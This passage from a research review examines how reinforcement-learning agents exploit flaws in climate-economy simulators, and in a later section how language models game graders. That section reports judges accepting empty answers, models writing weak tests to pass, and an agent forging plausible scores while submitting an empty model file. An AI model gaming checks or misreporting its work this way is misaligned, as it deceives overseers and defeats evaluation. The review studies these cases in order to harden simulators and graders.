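Zhang, Pang and Qin's other criticism, that saving only lowers reward, is less convincing because savings become capital and raise later output, as in DICE. Zhang, Pang and Qin, like Renting and colleagues, had noticed that the competition credited regions for high output, while the agents' reward came from consumption. An agent may therefore be maximising its reward even if it saves less than would be best for its score on the economic index.

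### Longer horizons and unchanged behaviour

An agent has no reason to prevent damage that comes after the last year of a simulation. Renting and colleagues found that damage in RICE-N cut output by only about 8.5% when nobody reduced emissions. They suspected that the simulation was ending before the worst damage, so they trained agents with horizons of 200 and 300 years. Damage rose to about 13% of output with the 200-year horizon and 22% with the 300-year horizon, but the agents cut emissions no more than before.

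Renting and colleagues concluded that rising temperatures had little effect on reward. Free-riding is another possible explanation. If a region pays 1 to prevent damage worth 10, spread equally over 27 regions, it gets back only 0.37. If the longer horizon makes the damage 2.6 times as large, in line with the rise from 8.5% to 22%, the region gets back 0.96, which is still less than it pays. Refusing to cut emissions is then each region's best choice, and the simulator scores it correctly.

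Discounting could have had the same effect, and the experiment can't separate these causes. It shows that a longer horizon isn't always enough to change behaviour, though a single agent acting for the whole world might well have responded to one.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) uses a different remedy. Its simulation covers 2016 to 2085 and adds 15 further years of climate damage to the final reward. Without that addition, cutting emissions in the last year would cost money and bring almost no benefit. Even with it, an agent has an incentive to cut emissions less towards the end, because the simulator counts up to 85 years of damage from a tonne emitted in 2016 but only about 15 from one emitted in 2085.

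### Which faults training reached

Renting and colleagues found most of the faults in RICE-N by sampling fixed actions and reading the equations. The trained agents played a smaller part:

| Fault | How people found it | What trained agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs don't hurt their target | Fixed tariffs, then the trade equations | Supplied normal behaviour for the comparison |
| Trade lowers reward | Fixed levels of trade | The study reports no test of whether they stopped trading |
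| Masking inflates the competition scores | Comparing short and long training | Scored worse on the indices with more training |
| Damage barely affects reward | Runs without mitigation | Did not cut emissions more when damage rose |

The trade fault was the most obvious one for an agent to exploit. An agent could do so by exporting less, and the gain was large for some regions. Renting and colleagues argue that an optimal learner would reach the point of maximum reward, but they deduce this from the sampled runs. Nobody has shown that RICE-N agents learned to give up trade.

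Masking worked in the opposite direction. Human entrants exploited it because it raised the score they were competing for, while agents that trained longer on their own reward moved away from it. A fault in a simulator can therefore be exploitable under one score and harmless under another.

The tariff fault mainly removed tariffs as a useful option. They hurt only the region that imposed them, so an agent would learn not to use them. The simulator was meant to show how countries can enforce climate agreements, so researchers could wrongly conclude from it that trade sanctions don't work.

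The dawdling in AYS is the only clear case in these studies where training revealed an unwanted way to earn reward. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. The AYS agents had only four actions, Wolf and colleagues repeated each experiment just three times, and most researchers measured whether agents reached a good outcome without checking for suspicious ways of reaching it. They also used simple models with few modules, which leaves fewer places for errors.

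### RICE-N after the audit

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presented a later version of RICE-N at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of the critics, Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar, co-wrote it. The critics also helped change the project's code, since Ecosyste.ms' *climate-cooperation-competition*, a page of data about the code repository, attributes 21 of 55 proposed changes to the username pjwozny.

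The new version compares the bilateral rules with a "Basic Club". One region proposes a minimum mitigation rate, and the regions that accept it form a club. Members charge each outsider a tariff, which rises with the gap between the club's rate and the outsider's own. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) had proposed similar rules in a separate *AI4GCC* paper, drawing on the European Union's carbon border charge and Nordhaus's idea of climate clubs.

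Both sets of rules considerably slowed the rise in temperature while slightly reducing production, and they spread the cost of emission cuts more fairly than no negotiation did. Rawat adds that the tariff-backed club sustained itself in the configurations the researchers tested.

That result suggests that the critics' main objection no longer applies. In the 2022 version, tariffs cost outsiders nothing, so they gave no one a reason to join. Rawat describes the new version's reward as based on consumption net of foreign tariffs, which also suggests that the problem was fixed. But if the simulator still uses masking to hold members to the club's rate, the software could be enforcing some of the cooperation.

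The bilateral rules still commit each region to the highest rate it has accepted. In 2022, that feature produced high mitigation even from random proposals. Comparing the trained agents with agents that propose and accept at random would therefore be more informative than comparing them with no negotiation. If random agents also slowed the warming, the effect would be due to the rules rather than the learning.

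Rawat points out another drawback of replacing the solver in RICE with learning agents. A solver's answer comes with a certificate that it is optimal, and running the solver again gives the same answer. Learning agents come with neither guarantee, and Zhang, Williams and colleagues don't commit to what kind of equilibrium theirs reach. If a policy looks strange, researchers therefore have to work out whether the simulator or the training caused it.

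### Penalties that agents learned to avoid

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues replaced masking with fines, so countries can break an agreement but are fined for it. Each year, four identical countries propose commitments to each other, accept or reject them, and then choose how much to cut emissions and how much to invest in protection against damage. An emulator of CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model, calculates the warming.

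Without fines, a country could raise its own reward by free-riding. When all four countries made the same fixed effort, each had a total reward of −21.78. If one country did less, its reward rose slightly to −21.69, while the reward of each other country fell to −21.87. The agents learned to free-ride, and together they did worse than if they had shared the effort equally.

| Fine for breaking a commitment | Combined reward from climate and policy costs | Peak warming |
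|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 °C |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | about 1.47 °C |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C |

With a low fine, agents broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments and paid the fines. Medium and high fines both ended the violations, but the high fine did so partly because agents stopped making ambitious promises. The average effort they accepted under the high fine was at most 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.83 under the medium fine.

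The medium and high fines would have looked equally good if Moll-Elsborg and colleagues had counted only broken promises. They noticed the difference because they also tracked what the agents had promised. The fines covered only methane, one of three ways to cut emissions, so an agent could also keep its methane promise and do less on energy or land use. Peak warming fell in all three cases with fines, so the agents can't have cancelled out the whole benefit this way.

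The researchers describe the framework as a proof of concept and warn against treating its numbers as predictions about real countries. But it shows agents adapting to the exact terms of a penalty, even in a model with only 81 combinations of climate actions.

### Several objectives instead of one

JUSTICE, which Biswas and colleagues introduced in 2025, models the economy in more detail. According to Rawat, it takes its economy, damage and emission-cutting modules from RICE50+, a model with 57 regions, and connects them to the FaIR climate emulator. FaIR avoids the slow warming of the older DICE module.

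The regions share a reward with two parts, one for a lower global temperature and one for higher economic output after climate costs. The researchers drew 100 sets of weights for the two parts and trained a policy for each. They kept the policies that no other policy beat on both temperature and output.

Reporting temperature separately makes an error in the damage function less harmful. If the function underestimates damage, it makes output on hot paths look too high, but the temperature score still shows that those paths are hot. A government could then choose a cooler policy from the set, whereas an agent with only a welfare score would already have made the trade-off itself. The error still distorts the estimate of how much output must be given up to avoid each degree of warming.

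Adding up weighted scores can also hide good compromises. Suppose that three policies lead to these results:

| Policy | Warming | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 1.5 °C | 90 |
| Middle | 2.2 °C | 96 |
| Hot | 3.0 °C | 110 |

No policy here beats another on both warming and output, so a government might reasonably choose the middle one. But no weighted sum of the two ranks it first, because it beats the cool policy only if a degree of warming counts for less than 8.6 units of output, and beats the hot policy only if a degree counts for more than 17.5. Training more agents with different weights would therefore not produce the middle policy. For this reason, Rawat calls the JUSTICE results an approximation to the range of efficient policies, with no guarantee that it is complete.

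Keeping the best of 100 trained policies also brings back the optimizer's curse. Rerunning the selected policies with a different climate or damage module would help identify those whose simulator scores were too high.

### The proposal for an aerosol agent

Well before RICE-N, *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed training an agent to control reflective aerosols. It describes the design and some preliminary climate simulations, but no trained agent.

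Each year the agent would choose one of ten amounts of aerosol for each of 73 bands of latitude, which gives 10^73 possible combinations. The proposed reward is

r = −max [a · |ΔP| + b · |ΔT|]

where ΔP and ΔT are the changes in rainfall and temperature since pre-industrial times, and a and b are weights. The maximum covers every cell of a global grid, so the worst-affected place determines the score. An agent couldn't make up for a failed monsoon in India with pleasant weather elsewhere. This avoids much of the problem with DICE's single temperature, although the reward still ignores ocean acidification.

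Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold planned to simulate the climate with HadCM3, an older full-scale model that takes about 15 hours to simulate one year. A million simulated years of practice would take 1,700 years on the same processor. They therefore proposed to train a neural network to emulate HadCM3, using 2,000 samples from it, and let the agent practise in the emulator.

The sampling plan could let an agent exploit errors in the emulator. Each sample would divide the aerosol at random among the bands, using a distribution chosen to discourage extremes. Because the shares always add up to one, the samples vary mainly in the aerosol's location and hardly in its total amount. The agent, however, would set each band separately and could inject far more or far less in total than any sample does. The emulator would then have to extrapolate, and the agent could gain from any cooling or rainfall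 the emulator predicted wrongly.

Another weakness is that the ten-year episodes are too short to include decades of rising carbon dioxide while the agent's aerosols mask the warming, or the rapid warming that would follow if a later government stopped the programme.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold intended to check learned policies in HadCM3 or other full climate models, which could expose errors in the emulator. The later studies with trained agents did less to check for such errors. Wolf and colleagues added slight random noise to the parameters of AYS and found that two of their four algorithms struggled much more. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced the CICERO-SCM emulator, proposes replaying learned emission paths in the original model. Rudd-Jones and colleagues and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues evaluated their agents in the same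 simulators used to train them, where a policy that depends on a simulator error keeps its high score.

Checking an aerosol policy in HadCM3 alone would not be enough. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold cite research showing that aerosol models respond very differently to the same injections. An agent's policy could therefore pass the check in HadCM3 but disrupt the monsoon in another equally credible model.

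## Which simulator flaws trained agents find in other fields

Agents trained in climate-economy simulators have produced only one clear exploit, the dawdling in AYS. Researchers in other fields have trained many more agents, and some have measured which flaws the agents find, how soon they find them and how much repairs help. Most of this work uses language models, so not all of it applies to a model made of equations.

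### Exploits that arise between parts

Of the simulators in this section, physics engines are the most like climate models, because they also step equations forward in time. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics engine, with boxes and ramps they could move. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. Seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because of two rules that cause no trouble separately. Agents could propel themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

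Before the researchers penalised leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and kept running. The penalty stopped this, but the engine still made errors in handling collisions. Hiders used those errors to force ramps out of the arena, and seekers used them to launch themselves into the air.

Another well-known agent, trained on a boat-racing game, kept circling to hit targets that reappeared and never finished the race. The AYS agents that delayed finishing had the same incentive, since finishing would have ended a steady flow of reward.

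*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. One agent sought out hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection shows that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often, because researchers rarely report agents that ignored a bug.

### An exact score and a predictable customer

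*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled case in a simulator with separate parts. Its agents handle customer requests, such as changing a travel booking. The simulator includes a database that enforces the company's rules and a language model that plays the customer. The reward comes from comparing the database with the correct final version. If the two differ in four places at the start, fixing one difference earns a quarter of the available reward.

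The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. Between runs, they changed only the simulated customer's temperature, a setting that controls how much its replies vary. They then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

| | Low-variety customer (temperature 0.1) | High-variety customer (temperature 1.0) |
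|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Tests with GPT-4.1 | In retail tasks, peaked around steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually better than the other agent |

In tests with DeepSeek, the first agent's results stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested it only with the customer from training would have seen no problem.

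Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the customer. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit an agent that had only adapted to one customer's way of writing. In either case, the exact check on the database didn't prevent the problem, because the fault came from the simulated customer. A climate-economy model could fail in the same way if it adds up welfare correctly but passes the wrong temperature to the damage module.

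The project's best model succeeded in 79.5% of benchmark tasks, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek played the customer in both training and these tests. The high-variety setting used for that model makes a decline that these tests would miss less likely, but a test with a different model playing the customer would be stronger evidence.

More random variation alone helped here, even though the same language model produced all the replies. A climate simulator could similarly draw new parameter values for each run. That would discourage an agent from relying on one value, but it would not remove an error that every draw shares, such as a missing feedback.

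### Which flaw comes first

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and some judges make mistakes such as accepting a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as the correct answer to a maths problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these mistakes a model in training would exploit first.

They studied 14 known patterns of empty answer. Before training, they measured p, the share of the model's responses that consist of a given pattern, and a, the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Each training step used 256 responses, so the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

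exposure = 256 · p · a

For example, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that makes up 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The first should therefore win, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

The small, 1.5-billion-parameter model produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training runs without further help led to no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns at different rates in an earlier round of training to vary p independently of a.

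They then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of them:

| Measured before training | Runs in which it picked out the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 |
| How often the model produces it | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern did not rank first on either factor alone. The researchers also ran six smaller tests with two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would win and a single factor predicted the other. The pattern that exposure predicted won in all six tests.

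Exposure also predicted when exploitation set in. In the main runs, this happened after models had received between 234 and 804 rewards from a pattern, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took. Exploitation did not set in within the 300 steps for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time and another 93.3%, yet on hard problems models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. A climate module that matches observations more closely on average could also be easier to exploit, if its remaining errors are large in states an agent can reach.

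The difficulty of the honest task mattered too. All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, and none of the runs on easy problems led to exploitation. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With groups of eight, of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer pushes the model by

√[7(1 − q) / 8q]

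At first, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

In four small tests, the pattern that the judge accepted less often won at first, but in three of them the other pattern had replaced it by the end. Once most answers in a group use one trick, only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still stand out. So how often a model finds a flaw by chance matters most early in training, and the size of the reward matters more later.

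These results support asking two of the four questions from the theory of reward errors: whether the agent can reach the error, and whether the gain from it is large compared with honest gains. They also show that the first question should cover how often the agent reaches the error, since an error it rarely reaches may go unused for a whole training run.

### When a known flaw takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when models will start to exploit a flaw that developers already know about. The researchers trained models to solve programming problems in two environments with loopholes. In one, a model could write its own weak test and pass that instead of the real ones. In the other, it could see a few example tests and write a program that returned just those answers. The researchers define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's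 attempts use the loophole.

Some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach the halfway point, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the onset. This is compatible with the findings on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns that competed within one run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings.

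SimHack is itself a small simulator, a model of the training process. For each programming problem, it tracks the chances S of a correct attempt, a cheating attempt and any other failure. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from these chances and updates them:

S(next) ∝ α · S + β

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β lets a rewarded trick on one problem make cheating more likely on others. Both depend on the batch and are estimated from earlier training runs.

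The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new settings. Its predictions of the median onset of cheating were off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps if the true onset is at step 200. Estimates from five real runs with the same settings were off by 23.5%. SimHack can be more accurate because onset varies from run to run, which makes an estimate from five runs noisy. It can simulate 100 runs with little compute. Its ranking of the settings by how soon cheating took over had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking.

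The model tended to start cheating earlier when the easy problems came first, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, when correct answers were too rare to compete with cheating. More attempts per problem also made cheating start earlier, probably because the model had more chances to discover the trick. Problem orders chosen with SimHack's help delayed the onset of cheating by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. They also slightly raised the share of correct programs written without cheating.

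SimHack needs a detector for the loophole and several runs in which models used it, so designers can't use it to find a flaw that nobody has noticed. It would be of little use for DICE, which is so fast that designers could train the agents and check whether they exploit a flaw. It might help with a slower coupled model, if a version that takes less compute had the same flaw.

### What repairs achieve

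After one flaw is repaired, the agent can move to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs they blocked the pattern that had won before, and another took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In the other two they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the winner didn't change. A designer who repairs the largest error first may therefore not change which flaw the agent exploits.

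*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that repairing many weaknesses together works better. It tested 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025 on long computer tasks, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it. The ordinary version of the environment let the agent read the grader's files, as public benchmarks often do. The hardened version limited file access, protected the grading code, checked each step and randomised intermediate results.

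| Environment | Runs with an exploit | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

The difference in success is too small to distinguish from chance. Protecting the grading process cut exploits by 41.5%, more than any other single measure, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%. The models had finished training before the test, so the figures don't show whether they would find the remaining exploits if they kept training in the hardened environment for millions of attempts.

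In the longer tasks, each step used files from the one before, much as the modules of a composite simulator do. The most common exploit was to forge an intermediate file and skip the work. In one case, an agent read the checking program and saw that it never loaded the trained model the agent had to submit. The agent then made up plausible scores for the results file and submitted an empty file as the trained model. The benchmark guards against forged files by recalculating earlier results.

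An agent that only sets a carbon price cannot forge files, but a language-model agent that ran the modules itself might be able to give the damage module an invented temperature. Even the coupled E3SM-GCAM model relies on users to supply aerosol emissions from a separate run, so a composite simulator would need to recalculate or verify every variable passed between modules.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examined hardening the checker during training. Models had to find a rule that explained why some trains in a puzzle go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak checker accepted any answer that labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter checker renamed all the trains before testing the rule, so these lists no longer worked.

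The researchers trained two identical models, one with the weak checker and one with the strict checker. For the model trained with the weak checker, the gap between the score it received and the score the strict checker would have given it kept growing. The gap stayed near zero for the other model.

Climate models allow tests similar to the renaming test. Relabelling a forest as managed should not change how much carbon it absorbs, and halving the time step should hardly change the warming. If a policy's score depends on such choices, it probably reflects an artefact. But these tests would miss a climate module that simulates warming too slowly, because that error doesn't depend on the labels or time step.

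Models took more shortcuts on harder tasks in these two studies as well. All 13 models in Thaman's study exploited the environment more often when the honest solution took more work, including two that never did so on the standard tasks. On Helff and colleagues' puzzles, models took 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest.

In climate-economy models, the counterpart of a hard problem is a target that few policies can meet without exploiting a model error. In DICE, holding warming to 1.5 °C requires an almost immediate end to emissions, so an agent rewarded only for meeting that limit would rarely earn any reward legitimately. A policy that met it through an error would then earn reward that most others did not. An agent that maximises welfare can choose from many decent policies, so a small error is less likely to dominate its training.

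### Training across many simulators

Training an agent in many simulators with different flaws may not avoid these problems, because it could encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and then does it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically which traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking, over tricks that work in one environment.

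*Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

Training on more simulators favors strategies that work in all of them over tricks that work in only one. As a rough example, suppose an agent has 10,000 training runs, split evenly among its simulators. In each simulator, it tries a trick that works only there in 1% of runs and a strategy that works everywhere in 0.05%. With one simulator, it is rewarded 100 times for the trick and five times for the general strategy. With 50 simulators, it has 200 runs in each, so it is rewarded twice for each trick but still five times for the general strategy. The general strategy catches up at 20 simulators. If the agent initially tried it a tenth as often, it would catch up at 200.

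Reward-seeking and reward hacking are different. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat in the racing game exploited its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward and behave well, for example if it expects a grader to catch any cheating. Most agents in climate simulators resemble the boat, since they are small networks that turn temperatures and capital stocks into control rates and can't reason about how they are scored.

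The general strategy such an agent learns might be sound climate policy, or it might exploit an error that all the simulators share. For example, training across the slow-warming economic models that Dietz and colleagues tested would have reinforced delay. An agent that can tell from its observations which simulator it is in could also learn a separate exploit for each.

Reward-seeking becomes a concern if the agent is a language model that can read about its simulators. The evidence that training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of one model what its grader wanted and what its users or developers wanted, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, which did not find the effect.

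### Where the comparison with climate models breaks down

When a lone brace fools a judge, there may be no similar answer that earns part of the reward, so a language model has to produce the brace by chance before training can reinforce it. Many errors in climate-economy models are smooth. If a climate module responds too slowly and makes delay look cheap, delaying slightly more earns a slightly higher score, and an agent can reach the exploit through many small improvements. The agent's starting habits should therefore matter less than they did for Lyu and colleagues' models.

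The small number of controls should have a similar effect. DICE has two decisions per period and AYS has four possible actions, so an untrained agent soon tries them all. But it would rarely try a particular long plan. An agent that picked AYS actions at random would do nothing for 20 years in a row about once in a trillion attempts. It could still learn such a plan if each extra year of waiting increased its reward, but probably not if the reward came only at the end. An aerosol agent with 10^73 possible actions a year would leave nearly all of them untried, so its starting habits would matter a great deal.

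The flaws also differ in how much reward an agent gains by exploiting them. A judge that accepts an empty answer gives full marks for no work, whereas many errors in DICE change welfare by a fraction of a percent. A solver will find a gain that small, but a learning agent may miss it amid the random variation in training.

Designers could still borrow the idea of measuring exposure before training. They could run an untrained agent a few thousand times and record how often it removes all emissions within five years or warms the climate beyond 4 °C, where the calibrated range of the DICE-2023 damage function ends. That would give them the first factor, how often the agent reaches a doubtful region. The second factor, the model's error in that region, is harder to measure. Lyu and colleagues could check their judge against an answer key, but none exists for a world 5 °C warmer, so designers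 would have to estimate the error by running the same policy in a different model.

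## Testing a learned policy in other models

Running a policy in a model it wasn't optimised for shows how much the policy depends on the original model's assumptions. Economists have done this on a large scale with policies from conventional solvers. For trained agents, the evidence so far comes from a narrower test that compares a fast emulator with the model it imitates.

### A hundred policies in a hundred models

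Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published modules into 100 climate-economy models, one for each possible combination:

| Module | Versions |
|---|---|
| Population, economy and emissions without climate policy | Five standard scenarios, SSP1 to SSP5 |
| Climate | FaIR and SNEASY, both simple climate models |
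| Cost of emission cuts | The DICE-2016 formula, with net carbon removal possible from 2050 or only from 2100 |
| Damage | DICE-2023; GIVE, which adds up damage to farming, health, energy use and coasts; two curves from *Few and not so far between*; and the growth damage of Burke and colleagues |

For each model, a solver found the schedule of emission cuts up to the year 2300 that gave the highest expected welfare. The researchers then scored each of the 100 schedules in all 100 models.

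They compared the schedules by their regret in each model, which is how much worse a schedule performs than the best policy for that model. The minimax regret rule, which goes back to 1951 work by the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the policy whose largest regret in any model is smallest.

An invented example with three policies and three models shows how the rule can differ from averaging. Climate damage is mild in models A and B and severe in model C.

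| Policy | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 100 | 98 | 60 | 86.0 | 60 | 16 |
| Medium cuts | 92 | 92 | 72 | 85.3 | 72 | 8 |
| Fast cuts | 80 | 82 | 76 | 79.3 | 76 | 20 |

Averaging favours slow cuts, which are best in two of the three models. Minimax regret favours medium cuts, which are never far from the best. Another rule, max-min, picks the policy with the best worst-case score, which here is fast cuts. Cai says max-min decisions are often too conservative because they depend only on the worst case.

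In the real test, the minimax regret policy cuts net emissions to zero in 2050. About 80% of the other candidates take longer, and 30% don't get there until after 2100. Peak warming under the minimax policy averages 2.2 °C and stays at or below 2.6 °C in every model. Across all 10,000 results, peak warming averages 2.6 °C and reaches 5 °C in the worst case.

Cutting emissions too slowly led to much higher regret than cutting them too fast. When a policy emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than was best for a model (about 50 years of carbon dioxide emissions at the 2020 rate), its regret was on average four times as high as when it emitted that much less. The largest regret was 15 times as high. The asymmetry persisted under the higher discount rate from DICE-2023.

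Most of the regret came from the damage and socioeconomic modules. Regret was highest in models where warming permanently slows economic growth. Policies optimised for SSP1, a scenario with low baseline emissions, cut emissions too little when the baseline was higher. The choice of climate module mattered less, but the researchers compared only two modern versions and set both to the same recent warming. Dietz and colleagues found a large effect because their comparison included older, faulty modules.

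Rennels and colleagues also used the solver to find the single policy with the highest average welfare across all 100 models. This policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax policy, which they take as a sign that averaging leads to higher emissions.

Another of their results complicates that reading. Among the 100 candidates, the policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. Yet average regret should rank policies in the same order as average welfare, since the best possible score in each model is fixed. In the invented example, the average regrets are 5.3, 6.0 and 12.0, which rank the policies in the same order as their average scores.

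The likely explanation is that the solver could optimize the averaging policy freely, whereas the average-regret rule was limited to the 100 candidates. If so, part of the thirty-year gap comes from that limit rather than aversion to regret. The date when emissions reach zero can also exaggerate the difference, because a policy may remove nearly all emissions by 2050 and take decades to remove the rest.

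### When a model in the test is faulty

Training an agent to minimise regret requires the best possible score for each model, which an exploitable error can inflate. Suppose that model A in the example has a bug, and that a fourth policy exploits it to score 130 there but only 50 in B and C. Every other policy now has a regret of at least 30 in A. The largest regrets become 30 for slow cuts, 38 for medium cuts, 50 for fast cuts and 48 for the exploit. Minimising the largest regret now selects slow cuts instead of medium cuts, so the bug changes the decision even though the chosen policy doesn't exploit it. Max-min still selects fast cuts, because it uses only each policy's lowest score.

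Rennels and colleagues had to prevent a similar problem. In the growth-damage module, cold countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland gain from warming. Over centuries, these gains compound to thousands of times the countries' normal output and outweigh the catastrophic losses of hot countries. A solver that maximised total output with this module would favour warming the planet, and every policy that didn't warm it would have enormous regret. The researchers therefore capped the gain at 500% of normal output, a limit they chose by judgement.

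An exaggerated damage estimate would distort minimax regret in the other direction. One faulty model has a weight of 1% when designers average over 100 models, but with minimax regret it can determine the result alone if its losses are large enough. Some of the simulated worlds also warm by up to 5 °C, beyond the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their damage function, so part of the case against slow cuts depends on extrapolation.

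Testing across models can't reveal a fault that all of them share. The 100 models are built from only 14 modules, and both cost modules use the DICE-2016 formula. Every model therefore assumes that the cost of an emissions cut doesn't depend on what came before, an assumption that Grubb and colleagues criticised. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they found few cost modules that fit their framework.

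The 100 policies are also fixed schedules that don't respond to new information. A trained agent that observes the temperature could cut emissions faster in a world that warms quickly, so it might have less regret than any of them. But it might just as well have learned to react to a pattern that exists only in its training model.

### Replaying an agent's emissions in the original model

*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a test for trained agents. The climate model CICERO-SCM takes about 0.4 seconds to simulate a year, so the ten million steps that training can require would take 46 days. The researchers replaced it with a neural network fitted to 20,000 of its runs. The network's typical temperature error was about 0.0004 °C, and each training step ran more than 100 times faster.

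To keep agents from exploiting the emulator outside its training data, the researchers tried to make the data cover everything the agents could do. They produced the 20,000 emission paths by randomly changing the yearly growth of five gases by up to 7.5% in either direction, whereas agents can change it by at most 5%.

That margin holds for a single year but not for a long run of cuts. An agent that lowers fossil carbon dioxide by the full 5% every year from 2016 to 2050 ends at 17% of baseline emissions. The random changes in the 20,000 training paths mostly cancel out, so by a rough calculation even the lowest path would still be at about 35%. An agent could therefore leave the range the emulator was trained on without breaking the yearly limit.

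The researchers' replay test can detect errors that result from this. They took 1,000 emission paths that agents had produced during training, ran them through CICERO-SCM and compared the resulting temperatures with the networks' predictions. In a game with four identical agents, where cutting energy emissions was the only useful action, the best network's error barely rose. Another type of network's error tripled, from 0.0007 to 0.0021 °C, but was still small.

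A tiny average error could still reverse the order of two similar policies, so the researchers also checked rankings. They gave each path a score that falls with its temperatures, once with the emulator and once with CICERO-SCM, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in opposite orders

For the best network, τ was 0.996 in the four-agent game and 0.997 in a game with ten different agents. A τ of 0.996 means that one pair in 500 switched order.

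These rankings use only temperature, but the agents' reward also includes the costs of cutting emissions. Many of the pairs are also probably easy to rank, because paths from early in training can differ greatly from later ones. Ranking only the best policies would be a harder test. The four-agent game provides better evidence because the researchers could also train agents directly with CICERO-SCM, and both sets of agents learned the same policy. Direct training would have taken too long in the ten-agent game.

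A short conference version of *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the speed-up comes "without compromising the climate-policy outcomes", but the revised full paper does not claim that the two models lead to equivalent policies.

Replay also can't detect errors that the emulator learned from CICERO-SCM. If CICERO-SCM made the world 0.5 °C too cool, the emulator would too, and replay would reveal only the 0.0004 °C difference between them. The network learned from a single calibration of CICERO-SCM, so it contains one estimate of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and aerosols. The researchers suggest training future emulators on a range of calibrations. Replaying the same paths in an unrelated model such as FaIR could also reveal inherited errors.

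### The missing cost of sulphur

The reward in this study has a fault that replay would also not reveal. It subtracts climate damage, the cost of emission cuts and the cost of adaptation, but has no separate term for the harm that sulphur dioxide does to health. The cooling from sulphur dioxide's aerosols therefore raises the agents' reward, with no deduction for the pollution.

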